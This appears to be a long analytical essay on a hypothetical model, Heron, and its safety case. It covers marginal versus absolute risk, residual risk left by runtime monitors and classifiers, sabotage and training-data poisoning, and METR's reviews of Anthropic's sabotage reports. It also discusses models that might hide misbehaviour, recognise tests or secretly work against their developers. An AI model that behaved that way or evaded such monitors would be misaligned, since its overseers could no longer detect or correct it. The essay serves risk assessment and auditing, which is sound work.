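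Even a four-month lag is a problem for Goal 6.3. If Heron equals the best closed models on 1 January, open models will catch up around the start of May. The claim that Heron adds little would be false for the first four months of a six-month safety case. For hacking, where the lag is seven months, it would be false for all six. The company could honestly make the claim about an older model, but for Heron it has to rely on its safeguards. Anthropic is in the same position with Claude Mythos 5, which it thinks could significantly help well-resourced attackers without restrictions on the model.

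When open models do catch up, Heron's marginal risk will fall only because the rest of the world has become more dangerous.

### When every developer makes the same argument

Williams and colleagues found that by October 2025 the safety policies of at least six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon) referred to marginal risk relative to competitors. If the companies all rely on this comparison at once, each can be right about how much risk it adds while the total risk is unacceptable.

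A simple model shows how. Suppose there are n developers, and a given attacker has a chance q of getting the necessary help from each one's model, independently of the others. Then:

chance that at least one model helps = 1 − (1 − q)ⁿ
amount that one developer adds = q(1 − q)ⁿ⁻¹

With ten developers and q at 50%, the attacker has a 99.9% chance of getting help. Yet each developer adds only about 0.1 percentage points to that chance, because the attacker would nearly always have found help elsewhere. All ten could truthfully report a tiny marginal risk, and their figures would add up to only about 1 percentage point.

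Standards can also slip over time. Williams and colleagues worry that one careless company could lead many others to loosen their safeguards together, or that small increases in risk could go unnoticed until they add up. If each of 20 releases raises the total risk by 5%, the total ends up about 2.7 times as high. OpenAI promises to stay more protective than the developer it compares itself with. This slows the decline but doesn't stop it, because a company can stay slightly better than a competitor that keeps getting worse. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it lower its standards because a rival had killed more passengers. European transport regulation uses comparison in the other direction, by requiring a new system to be at least as safe as the existing state of the art.

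The usual reply is to report both marginal and absolute risk. In the ten-developer example, a company that used Anthropic's definitions would have to publish an absolute risk of 99.9% alongside its marginal risk of 0.1%, so readers would see that the low marginal figure is not reassuring. Anthropic promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant absolute risk, even if its marginal contribution is small. If the industry-wide risk is high and Anthropic goes ahead partly because of a marginal argument, it must also explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors' and what it has done to encourage regulation. If that argument plays a major role in the decision, the chief executive's approval is no longer enough, and the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, must both approve the report.

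GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes reporting absolute risk alongside marginal risk as valuable because it lets Anthropic signal that the industry as a whole has become too dangerous. This is better than publishing the marginal figure alone, but it only informs people. A company can report a high absolute risk, follow every step and still release the model. The ratings also need to be precise enough to show when the two risks differ. In February, Anthropic gave known biological and chemical weapons the same rating, "very low but not negligible", on both measures, so readers could not tell whether the two risks were equal or merely fell into the same broad category.

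For Heron, the company should state both risks as numbers, explain its reasoning, and use the marginal figure to decide where an extra safeguard would help. It should not subtract the risk from other companies' models and present the remainder as the risk from Heron.

### Relying on outside defences

Goal 6.4 depends on people outside Heron's company. Tse and colleagues call this *societal resilience*, a society's capacity to withstand harm from AI and recover from it. Their examples include better network defences and compulsory checks by companies that make DNA to order. In their view, whether a model is acceptable to release could depend on how well defended the society is.

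The claim is weakest for biological weapons. Anthropic considers robust defences against them hard to build, and notes that an attack might come without early warning. Network defenders have more options, since they can repair software and restore data from backups, but attackers are getting faster. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an October 2026 finding that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.AI, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before the fixes had reached users. A safety case that relies on quick software updates should therefore state how long users take to install them, which can be long after the developer publishes the fix.

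A lack of past incidents is poor support for this claim. Özcan and colleagues wrote in 2025 that widespread catastrophic misuse of open-weight models had not yet occurred, and warned against treating this as evidence of safety. The defences may have worked, or nobody capable may have tried. Heron's company should name the outside defence it relies on, find out who runs it, and ask them for test results. Until it has those results, Goal 6.4 should stay undeveloped and earn no credit.

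### Before releasing weights

If Heron's company published the weights, Goals 6.1 and 6.2 would no longer cover most of the misuse, so almost all the evidence would have to come from work done before the release.

As with a model that someone might steal, the company would have to test what Heron can do after retraining, and filtering the training data would help. Tse and colleagues add that a developer should repeat the affected tests whenever it materially changes the model's training, tools or form of release.

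The company can also release the model in stages. Z.AI, which helped write the framework by Tse and colleagues, did this with GLM-5.3, citing the risk of misuse. Selected security partners tested the model in controlled settings, then more users got access through a hosted service. Z.AI published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. The Firefox result suggests that the model still had considerable hacking ability after this process. Staging gives defenders time to prepare and the developer a chance to reconsider, but the final stage still makes the same abilities available to everyone.

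After publication, the developer can search public hosting sites for modified copies, or watch for misuse of similar hosted models and guess that the released model is being misused in the same way. Tse and colleagues accept that these methods miss most use. They advise suspending a release if the model crosses one of their "red lines" for unacceptable harm. Heron's company can publish the weights later but can't withdraw them once they are published, so it should keep the model hosted if the worst-case tests are inconclusive.

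## Adding up the risk that runtime controls leave

Goal 1 of Heron's safety case sets a limit on the total risk, so the company has to add up the risk that remains under every branch. Runtime controls reduce only part of that total, and improving them cannot bring it below the risk from the attack steps they cannot affect.

### The floor

Let R be the total risk if Heron had no runtime controls but kept all its other protections. Let r be the share of R that feasible runtime controls could reach, and e the fraction of that share that they remove. The risk left over is:

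residual risk = R(1 − re)

Since e cannot exceed 1, the residual risk is at least R(1 − r). An attack with several steps belongs in the reachable share if a runtime control could block at least one step it depends on.

In this invented example, one unit is a 1 in 10,000 chance that Heron causes a mass-casualty event between January and June 2027. Without runtime controls, the risk is 4 units, of which 3 are reachable, so r is 0.75.

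- With e at 0.90, the residual is 4 × (1 − 0.75 × 0.90) = 1.30 units.
- With e at 0.99, it is 1.03 units.
- With perfect controls, it is 1.00 unit.

Raising the share of reachable risk that runtime controls stop from 0.90 to 0.99 cuts the amount that gets through by a factor of ten, but the total remaining risk falls by only about a fifth.

The company can check whether better controls could be enough before it pays for them. The floor is within the company's limit, L, only when r is at least 1 − L/R. For a limit of 0.8 units, r would have to be at least 0.80. Heron's r is 0.75, so no classifier can bring the total within that limit.

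### A gap counted as a limit

Suppose that half a unit of the reachable risk goes unmonitored, as Anthropic's contractor traffic did. If e is 0.90 for the 2.5 units the company does monitor, 0.25 units of that risk remain. Adding the 0.50 units it does not monitor and the 1.00 unit that no runtime control could reach gives a total of 1.75 units.

If the company classifies the unmonitored half unit as structural, the total is still 1.75, so a reviewer who checks only the sum will find nothing wrong. But the floor appears to be 1.50 instead of 1.00, which hides the fact that the company could reduce the risk by 0.45 units by extending its existing controls to that half unit. Improving those controls from 0.90 to 0.99 on the 2.5 units they already cover would reduce it by only half as much.

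The safety case should therefore report three figures: the risk that gets past working controls, the risk from oversight gaps, and the structural risk.

### Failures that the parts share

So far e has been a fixed number, but sabotage before deployment can change it. Suppose there is a 10% chance that someone weakened Heron's classifiers before launch and cut e from 0.90 to 0.30. In that case 2.10 of the 3 reachable units get through, and the total is 3.10. The expected total is:

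0.9 × 1.30 + 0.1 × 3.10 = 1.48

Two teams could easily both overlook the extra 0.18 units. The team responsible for the hosted service measured classifiers that it believed were working, while the team responsible for sabotage may have counted only direct damage. The company should also report 3.10 alongside the average of 1.48, because the average alone doesn't show how bad the unlucky case is.

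This calculation treats sabotage as independent of how many people attack. An insider who weakens a filter might tell accomplices, and the attacks would then increase just when the filter stopped working. The simpler formula depends on further assumptions:

- **Attackers do not change routes.** Anthropic expects better controls on its service to make stealing weights comparatively more attractive. If raising e from 0.90 to 0.99 drove enough attackers to theft to add 0.27 units there, the whole improvement would disappear.
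- **The figure for e reflects risk, not the number of attempts.** Suppose amateurs send 99% of harmful requests but account for half the risk, and the controls stop 95% of amateur attempts and 50% of skilled ones. The controls stop about 95% of attempts but remove only 72.5% of the risk.
- **Each attack appears once.** If someone steals Heron and then misuses it, the harm belongs under theft or misuse, not both.

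Adding the chances together also slightly overstates the chance of at least one event. At a few chances in 10,000 the error is negligible.

### Anthropic's August 2026 breakdown

Anthropic uses a different calculation for misalignment, which here means that a model's own reasoning leads it towards clearly objectionable behaviour. As thezvi sets out, the company divides the risk into three types and treats each as a product:

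risk = probability that it occurs × expected harm if it does × fraction of the harm left unmitigated

"Pervasive" misalignment shows up across a broad range of inputs, and "context-dependent" misalignment appears under conditions narrow enough for tests to miss. Anthropic's report makes roughly the following claims about the factors.

| Type of misalignment | Probability and harm | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|
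| Known | Likely to exist, by definition; expected harm low | Likely |
| Unknown and pervasive | Very unlikely; no separate claim about the harm | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown and context-dependent | Expected harm low | Likely |

The "unmitigated fraction" serves much the same purpose as 1 − re in Heron's formula, but it combines everything that might limit the harm, so a reader cannot tell how much of the mitigation depends on runtime controls. Heron's company could keep Anthropic's three factors and split the last one to separate the harm that runtime controls prevent from the harm that other measures prevent.

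thezvi accepts the breakdown as an accounting identity but doubts its usefulness, because nobody knows how to measure the factors. There is also a problem with multiplying them. If models were better at hiding misbehaviour than Anthropic believes, misalignment would be more likely to have escaped notice and harder to mitigate.

An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the models are good at hiding. If they are not, misalignment has a 5% chance of occurring and 20% of its harm would go unmitigated, for a product of 1%. If they are, the figures are 30% and 80%, for a product of 24%. The correct average is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 24%, or 3.3%. Averaging each factor separately and then multiplying would give just under 2%.

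Greater uncertainty was a sound reason for Anthropic's move from "very low" to "low". Uncertainty that spans factors of ten raises the expected risk, even when the true figure is as likely to be ten times lower than the best guess as ten times higher. For example, if a company's best guess is 0.1%, and it thinks 0.01%, 0.1% and 1% are equally likely, the expected risk is 0.37%, nearly four times the best guess.

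thezvi also points out that Anthropic rated the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment as "low". A total cannot be smaller than one of its parts, so "very low" was not available for the whole, whatever the other claims supported.

### When a range or a category is more honest

All three inputs to Heron's formula are hard to know. R describes Heron running without runtime controls, which the company hopes never to observe. Estimating the share r requires comparing hacking by strangers with misbehaviour by the model, and the evidence for the two has little in common. Only e comes from direct tests, and a good score on those can still mislead. A monitor that recognises 90% of attacks but reads a random quarter of the traffic detects a one-off attack only 22.5% of the time. If it reads the traffic afterwards, it may not prevent any attacks.

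Tests also go out of date. Axios quotes Anthropic as admitting that it was less confident about its internal Model 2 than in earlier reports, because its most concrete tests no longer registered increases in capability. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* by Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) attributes a broader lack of stable scientific consensus to the rapid pace of change.

Heron's company could acknowledge this by using ranges. If R is between 2 and 8 units, r between 0.60 and 0.90, and e between 0.80 and 0.95, the residual risk is between 0.29 and 4.16 units. The extremes are unlikely, since every input would have to be at its best or worst at once. But the limit of 0.8 is well inside the range, so the company cannot show from this evidence that Heron meets it. Reporting only "1.30 units" would suggest a precision the company does not have. If the whole range were above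 or below the limit, its width would hardly affect the decision.

A range needs some basis for its upper and lower bounds. The company has one for theft by criminals, because it can test its defences, but probably not for backdoors of a kind that nobody has studied. For those, it is more honest to use an ordered category such as "low", provided that the company defines the category and explains what would move the risk into the next one.

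In October 2025, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the risk "very low, but not fully negligible". Anthropic's rating for Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 was "very low, but higher than for previous models", and by August the rating was "low". These categories are useful for showing that the risk rose, but they don't show whether it doubled or increased a hundredfold.

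Broad categories can also cover quite different situations. METR had access to a private version of Anthropic's risk report and other confidential data when it reviewed the company's assessment of the danger that AI will speed up AI research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. These findings are compatible because the threshold is meant to give warning before the danger arrives. A reader who saw only the "low" rating would miss the second finding, which is more urgent.

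Risk categories cannot be summed. Five branches rated "low" could together deserve a rating of "medium". If the company cannot put even rough bounds on a branch's risk, it should leave that branch out of the sum and say in the headline that the total excludes it.

### When the floor is too high

Suppose the company trusts its original estimates, so the residual risk is 1.30 units against a limit of 0.8. It breaks the total down like this:

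- theft of the weights, 0.50;
- sabotage before deployment, 0.20;
- harmless-looking answers that attackers build on offline, 0.20;
- poisoned training data, 0.10;
- misuse of the public service that gets past the controls, 0.20;
- misbehaviour in internal use that gets past the controls, 0.10.

Withholding a dangerous model from release would remove the risks from public misuse and from answers that attackers take away, but the total would still be 0.90. The weights would remain on the company's servers, and any tampering with the training or the monitors would already have happened. Anthropic's Model 2 is an example. It is unreleased, but Axios reports that the company uses it heavily for coding, agentic work and generating data.

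Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, makes the same point about rules that only block dangerous deployments. Someone could still steal a model that a company had judged too dangerous to deploy, or the methods for training it. Those methods should have their own entry in Heron's register, because deleting the weights does not remove them. Westover adds that such rules discourage companies from releasing models, which leaves the public less aware of what AI can do.

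The table gives the effect of each option on the invented total, starting from 1.30 each time.

| Option | Effect | New total |
|---|---|---|
| Raise e to 0.99 | Less misuse and misbehaviour gets through | 1.03 |
| Withhold release | No public misuse and no answers to carry away | 0.90 |
| Improve security | The chance of theft halves | 1.05 |
| Keep fewer copies | Deleting two of five equally exposed copies cuts theft to 0.30 | 1.10 |
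| Reduce capability | Every attack is 40% less likely to cause mass casualties | 0.78 |
| Accept the risk openly | None | 1.30 |

Reducing Heron's capability is the only option that meets the limit by itself, because it lowers the risk on every branch. It is also the option that makes Heron less useful, and it may be hard to achieve for skills like hacking. Withholding release and halving the chance of theft would together bring the total to 0.65.

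Accepting a risk does not change it, which is why Ziosi and colleagues exclude acceptance from their definition of mitigation. A company that accepts 1.30 units of risk still has to report that Heron exceeds the limit, because any result would be acceptable if the company could raise the limit afterwards to match it.

### What a delay buys

The remaining option is to train the model later. On 30 November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main reasons, according to the paragraph that StanislavKrym (2026) reproduces in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, were to improve the security of the weights and the model's alignment. No incident or credible suspicion of one prompted the decision. Amodei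 calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

If Heron's company waited six weeks into the 26-week period before training Heron, the theft risk within the period would fall from 0.50 to at most about 0.38 units, because Heron cannot be stolen before it exists. But much of that reduction depends on where the period ends. The weekly risk would be the same once the weights existed, and the company's older models would be on the servers throughout. The delay permanently lowers the floor only if the company uses the time to improve something. For example, if better security halves the weekly chance of theft, the benefit continues for as long as the company keeps the weights.

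The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. The effect is small because the company's other research continues while pretraining waits.

That estimate covers only when dangerous models arrive. Judging whether the delay was worthwhile for security also requires an estimate of how well the company can protect those models when they do. Six weeks might be enough to close several known holes, but it is very unlikely to be enough to stop a determined intelligence service. Anthropic could let others check the benefit by publishing what it changed and how much longer a simulated theft took afterwards.

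Lifland expects more from a waiting period, during which a company may not use a new model to develop more capable ones. Amodei has committed Anthropic to experimenting with a 14-day version. Lifland's median estimate is that a 14-day wait, if applied throughout the coming period of rapid progress, would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. For a wait of 60 to 90 days, the estimated delays are about two months and 3.5 to 5 months, respectively. A waiting period could also help prevent sabotage, because staff would have time to examine a model before it worked on its successor, but it would not help prevent theft.

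### Whether companies will make high-assurance cases at all

A *high-assurance* safety case would show that the chance of catastrophe is very low even for a model capable of causing one. There is a serious argument that AI companies are unlikely to produce such cases and will carry on without them. If so, carefully adding up the residual risk might change nothing.

The point about feasibility is strong. Westover writes that nobody currently knows how to make a compelling safety case for a dangerously capable model, even in theory. Heron's branches support it too. The theft branch would need security against the most capable states, which is RAND's highest level, and no frontier developer claims to have that.

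Evidence about the model's intentions is no easier to get. Suppose a company thinks there is a 10% chance that its model is secretly working against it and wants to reduce this to 0.5%. A clean audit would be enough only if the audit catches about 95.5% of such models. To establish that rate with 95% confidence, the audit team would have to find all 65 of 65 planted examples. The planted examples would also have to resemble models that really are working against their developers, which nobody knows how to guarantee.

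The prediction that companies will not slow down has held up less well, since competition evidently does not rule out every costly pause. In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, says that a breach by its own models forced the company to pause model training. Anthropic then delayed pretraining, although no incident had forced it to.

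These pauses are still weak evidence that a company would wait until it had a convincing safety case. They lasted weeks or were temporary, and the companies chose when to end them. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) that temporary changes of pace were a good first step but called for "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier". Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. Amodei, more hopeful, writes that the right choices can make the risks "very small", though never zero (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). A company that shares Amodei's view might wait for its safety case. If Lifland is right, a company that waited would probably lose its place among the leaders, and there is no evidence so far that any company would accept that unless others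 slowed down too.

Westover worries that safety cases will then do harm, because a company under pressure could get a dangerous model approved by auditors who lack a reliable method. Part of this objection applies only to narrow safety cases, since Westover complains that a rule about deployments ignores security, and Heron's case counts theft from the moment the weights exist. But the pressure to reach a favourable answer would be just as great, and a total built from uncertain estimates is easy to push below a limit. Raising r from 0.75 to 0.85 and e from 0.90 to 0.95 would lower Heron's estimated residual risk from 1.30 units to 0.77, just inside the limit, without any change to Heron.

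The company can make this harder by fixing the limit and the method before it sees the results, and by publishing the total even when it is too high. Its headline would then read "Heron's estimated risk is 1.30 units against a limit of 0.8, and most of the excess comes from theft". That is a failed safety case, but a board could see from it where the next month of work should go, and a regulator could act on it.

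## How auditors check the split

A company can lower its estimated risk by claiming that runtime controls reach a larger share of it, so an outside auditor needs to check how the company sorted the attack steps. Buyers of security products have a similar problem. A vendor can call a firewall secure and then, after a break-in, say the customer was responsible for guarding the machine room. Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408), an international security standard, requires the vendor to state in writing which threats the product handles and which it leaves to its operating environment, and an evaluator then checks that division.

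### How Common Criteria divides the threats

Under Common Criteria (2022), the vendor writes a document called a security target, in roughly this order:

1. List the threats. Each threat consists of an attacker, something of value and a harmful action, such as a paid hacker copying confidential files from a company network.
2. List the assumptions about the product's surroundings, for example that its users will not write down their passwords.
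3. Write objectives for the product and separate objectives for its *operational environment*, meaning the people, machines and buildings around it. The product, the environment or both together can counter a threat.
4. Trace the objectives back to the list. Every threat and assumption needs at least one objective, and every objective has to serve at least one item on the list.
5. Justify the tracing by explaining why the threat would be countered if the objectives were achieved. Making an attack less likely or limiting its damage can be enough.

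The evaluator's manual for Common Criteria (2022) turns these rules into checks. The evaluator confirms that each threat has its three parts and that the division between product and environment is clear. If no objective supports an assumption, the evaluator gives a fail verdict. Linking an objective to an assumption also requires a justification, although one sentence is enough when the objective merely restates the assumption.

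Suppose Heron's company treated its hosted service as the product. Part of the tracing might look like this:

| Threat | Objective for the hosted service | Objective for the environment |
|---|---|---|
| A user asks for weapons help | Classifiers block the answer | None |
| An outsider copies the weights | None | Storage servers reject any request with a single approval |
| An attacker perfects a jailbreak offline, then uses it | Monitors notice the attack | Staff repair the weakness within days |

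If a threat had "None" in both columns, nobody would be handling it. Heron's first draft would fail because it included the assumption that nobody steals the weights but no objective to support it.

Common Criteria also forbids assumptions about the product itself, because the evaluation is meant to test claims about it. If Heron's company drew the product's boundary around its entire laboratory, the storage servers would become part of the product, and the company could no longer assume they were secure.

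### Where the method falls short

The evaluator checks that the environment's objectives would be sufficient if someone achieved them, but not whether anyone has. Common Criteria states that assumptions are "not tested in any way". This is reasonable for a firewall, because the vendor doesn't control the customer's premises and the customer can inspect them. Heron's company controls both the hosted service and the storage servers. If it assigned the servers to the environment, the evaluator wouldn't test them, and no customer could make up for that.

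The standard also takes the list of threats as given. The evaluation does not cover how the vendor arrived at this list, though the standard warns that an evaluation's usefulness depends strongly on the list's quality. A security target that omitted a platform, as Anthropic's February 2026 risk report omitted the contractor platforms, could pass every tracing check.

An evaluation's assumptions can exclude the most important threats. METU's *Data Protection and Security*, a university course, gives the example of Windows 2000, which earned EAL4, the fourth of seven assurance levels, in an evaluation sponsored by Microsoft. But the evaluation used a set of requirements meant for a "non-hostile and well-managed user community" and for inadvertent or casual attempts to breach security. The rating was therefore weak evidence about determined attackers, the ones most buyers worry about.

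Evaluators can also be too lenient. In 2008, security researchers showed that criminals could extract card details and PINs from two widely used payment terminals. One of the terminals had passed a Common Criteria evaluation, though no government body had certified it. The banks' trade association refused to name the laboratory that did the evaluation. Manufacturers usually choose and pay the laboratory, which gives it a reason to be lenient. Light Blue Touchpaper's *How Certification Systems Fail* introduces an article that links undetected flaws in certified banking systems to a failure to follow the Ware report, an early American study of computer security.

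### A procedure for AI safety cases

An auditor of an AI company would have to question the list of threats and test the controls outside the product. No published audit of an AI company appears to have sorted attack steps this way, so the following procedure is a proposal.

1. Rebuild the list of attack steps. The auditor writes a list before reading the company's, using MITRE's ATLAS catalogue for human attackers and something like Anthropic's eight pathways for the model's own misbehaviour. The auditor also asks for an inventory of every system that stores the weights or carries traffic to the model. The contractor platforms belonged in such an inventory, but no general catalogue of attacks would have mentioned them.
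2. Demand a reason for each structural label, based on the questions in the sorting test.
3. Try to refute the label. An engineer on the audit team spends a fixed time, perhaps a day, trying to name a runtime control that would reach the step. If another company already runs one on a similar service, the label is probably wrong.
4. Trace each unreachable step to another control, its evidence and its owner. The auditor reads the evidence, tests the control and talks to the owner, who may not know that the register lists them. A control that traces to no step should also raise questions, because its test results may be making the case look stronger than it is.
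5. Compare past incidents with the labels. For each incident in the company's records, the auditor finds the attack step and the label it had at the time. If the step is missing, the list was incomplete. If the company labelled it structural and then prevented a repeat with an ordinary runtime control, the label was wrong.
6. Recheck after any event that forces a review of a register entry, and whenever a new kind of monitor becomes available.

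The two lists also give a rough estimate of how many steps both parties missed, by the same method that biologists use to count fish in a lake. Suppose the company lists 36 steps, the auditor lists 32, and 28 are on both lists. Together they have found 40. The auditor found 28 of the company's 36, or about 78%. If the auditor found the same share of all the steps there are, then:

estimated total = 36 × 32 / 28 ≈ 41

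So about one step is still missing. This estimate is probably too low, because it assumes the two lists are independent. If both parties worked from ATLAS, they would both miss whatever ATLAS leaves out.

Rechecking takes much less work if the first assessment was repeatable. *A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (Huang, Halak and Kang, 2026) uses a fixed version of ATLAS and scores a project's controls from 0 to 3 based on files that an outsider can inspect. A program then calculates how feasible each attack technique remains. The same scores always give the same result, so an auditor can trace any change in the result to a particular control or rule.

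Huang and colleagues tried this on five open-source projects by raising a chosen set of controls to the top score. The summary score fell from 198 to 184 for one project, KServe, and from 324 to 266 for another. The worst-case risk did not change, because it depended on controls outside the chosen set. Heron's risk has a floor for the same reason. The method is untested on AI companies, and people still have to decide which controls counter which techniques. An auditor would also have to separate runtime controls from the others, because the method doesn't do so.

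### When two reviewers disagree

An auditor should also check how much the labels depend on who assigns them. In this invented example, two reviewers sort the 40 steps separately before discussing them.

| | Reviewer B: structural | Reviewer B: reachable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A: structural | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| Reviewer A: reachable | 4 | 20 | 24 |
| Total | 16 | 24 | 40 |

They agree on 32 of the 40 steps, so their raw agreement is 0.80. But some of that would happen by chance. Each reviewer calls 40% of the steps structural, so if they assigned the labels at random in those proportions, they would agree on 0.4 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.52 of them. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

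kappa = (0.80 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.58

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce, and 1 means perfect agreement. With only 40 steps, the 95% confidence interval is wide, roughly 0.32 to 0.84, so a kappa of 0.65 in the next audit would be no evidence that the sorting had improved.

The eight disputed steps are more useful than the score. The reviewers might disagree about a fact that someone can look up, such as whether a coding agent can reach the storage servers. They might have interpreted the system boundary differently, in which case the company should rewrite it. Or they might disagree about whether a control is feasible. The safety case should then describe the dispute and give runtime controls no credit for that step until someone has built and tested the control.

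Kappa counts every step equally, although a dispute about weight theft could matter more than the other seven disputes combined. Agreement also doesn't make the labels right, since two reviewers with the same training could agree on all 40 steps and mislabel the same five.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's reports

METR has published the most detailed outside reviews of arguments like Heron's. *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (October 2025) examines the claim that Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed very little risk of sabotage. Anthropic gave a small METR team the unredacted report, a draft critique by one of its internal teams, and samples of test data. METR also asked Anthropic to confirm a list of assumptions, such as that nobody had trained the model in a way that would silently reduce a relevant ability.

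METR cannot publish Anthropic's answers. It tried to check them by interviewing employees who had not seen the answers, but completed only one interview before finishing the review. METR noticed no substantial inconsistencies.

METR's questions uncovered one error. Anthropic first answered that its training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report.

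METR agreed that the risk was low and approved the redactions, which were small and marked in the text. One of its doubts was about the pathways in which a model poisons training data or sabotages safety research. Anthropic had not explained how it judged the complexity of these attacks, and METR thought the complexity probably depended on the company's precautions. Without any precautions, current models might be capable of the attacks. An auditor would therefore have to examine the precautions as well as the model.

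METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (March 2026) covers Claude Opus 4.6. METR asked more than two dozen questions and saw all five redacted passages. It thought the redactions were reasonable, although Anthropic could have published some information from one of them with little downside. METR again agreed with the conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible, but it found the supporting evidence weaker than Anthropic did. For example, the model might have recognised that some tests were tests. METR was more confident in the conclusion because the model had already been public for weeks without a major incident.

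That review also recommends red-teaming Anthropic's review processes, including its scans of training environments and reviews of code changes. Heron's company would need the same kind of evidence to support its goals on poisoning and sabotage.

The third and most critical review, METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (May 2026), concludes that the section does not adequately support its claim that the catastrophic risk is very low. The section's main evidence was a survey in which 16 employees judged whether Claude Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a probability below 50%, so an employee who thought the probability was 40% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was 0.1%.

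Five employees initially gave a higher answer, and Anthropic contacted them to clarify. One of the five never directly answered the question, but Anthropic's report counted this as a "no" (METR, 2026). METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because of its own tests and the model's months in public use. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the original report.

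A conclusion can be right even if the argument for it fails. The distinction matters most for the next model, which will have no months-long record of public use when the company decides whether to deploy it.

METR published two versions of each of its 2026 reviews, one on the report it first received and one that accounts for Anthropic's revisions. METR (2026) recommends the first version to readers of the March review. Readers can compare the versions to see what the review changed. For example, METR objected that Anthropic had not explained why clean data would counteract subtle poisoning, and dropped the objection after Anthropic revised the report.

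### Whether anyone has tested the exclusions

None of the three reviews systematically tested what Anthropic had left out. The March review came closest, with two comments on scope. In the first, METR considered misbehaviour that starts among copies of the model outside the company and then spreads inside. This threat seemed "assumed away without being reasoned about" because Anthropic had limited its overall assessment to internal deployment. METR removed the comment after Anthropic's revisions. In the second, METR asked Anthropic to restore an assumption from its 2025 report that no other major AI developer uses Claude at scale. If that assumption were false, the case against sabotage at other developers would be much weaker.

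In both sabotage reviews, METR also agreed that low risk on each of Anthropic's pathways implies low sabotage risk overall. This is a judgment that the list of pathways is complete enough, but METR did not publish its own list for comparison.

The contractor lapse shows what this kind of review can miss. METR did not review the two sections of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that covered chemical and biological weapons, the threats for which the missing filters mattered most. An auditor who asked for an inventory of all traffic to the models would have had a fair chance of finding the lapse.

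METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers more companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in this pilot assessment of misalignment risks from AI agents they use internally. METR states that, except where the report notes otherwise, no additional redacted information was important to its conclusions. The pilot is useful evidence about internal deployment, but Heron's theft branch, which concerns outsiders copying the weights, would need a different assessment.

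### What the law requires

Several laws now cover weight security, internal use or outside review, but none of those below requires an auditor to check how a company sorted its attack steps.

Companies can use the European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter set a security goal that names the attackers they intend to stop, including insiders. They assess severe risks throughout a model's life and bring in independent evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or no qualified evaluator is available. The Act's duties for these models began on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. How the Act applies to internal use is less settled, and The Next Web reports that some lawyers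 think a research exemption excludes companies' tests of their own models.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework describing how they secure unreleased model weights, manage catastrophic risk from internal use, and use third parties to assess risks. They must also send summaries of their assessments of internal use to the state. But the law does not set a minimum level of security or require an independent audit, so a company could comply by accurately describing security that would not stop a foreign intelligence service.

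New York's RAISE Act takes a similar approach from 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster describes it in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. How useful these audits are for structural limits will depend on their scope. If an auditor checks only whether a company follows its own framework, the company could pass even if it left a platform out of that framework.

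### Secrecy, independence and expertise

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes audits of whole companies, including their internal deployment, information security and decision-making. Structural limits would be well within that scope. Several contributors work for organisations that assess AI companies, three of them at METR, so they have a professional interest in more auditing, but they are open about how much work remains.

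One proposal defines four levels of assurance. The first is the best of current practice, and the proposal recommends the second as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. The third and fourth levels, at which auditors would take much less on trust, are not yet technically or organisationally feasible. An auditor could rule out significant deception by the company only at the fourth level.

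For now, an auditor who checks Heron's labels would depend partly on the company's honesty and memory, because the company supplies the inventory of systems and would omit any platform it has forgotten. The auditor could compare the inventory with records that the company did not write for the audit, such as its cloud providers' bills.

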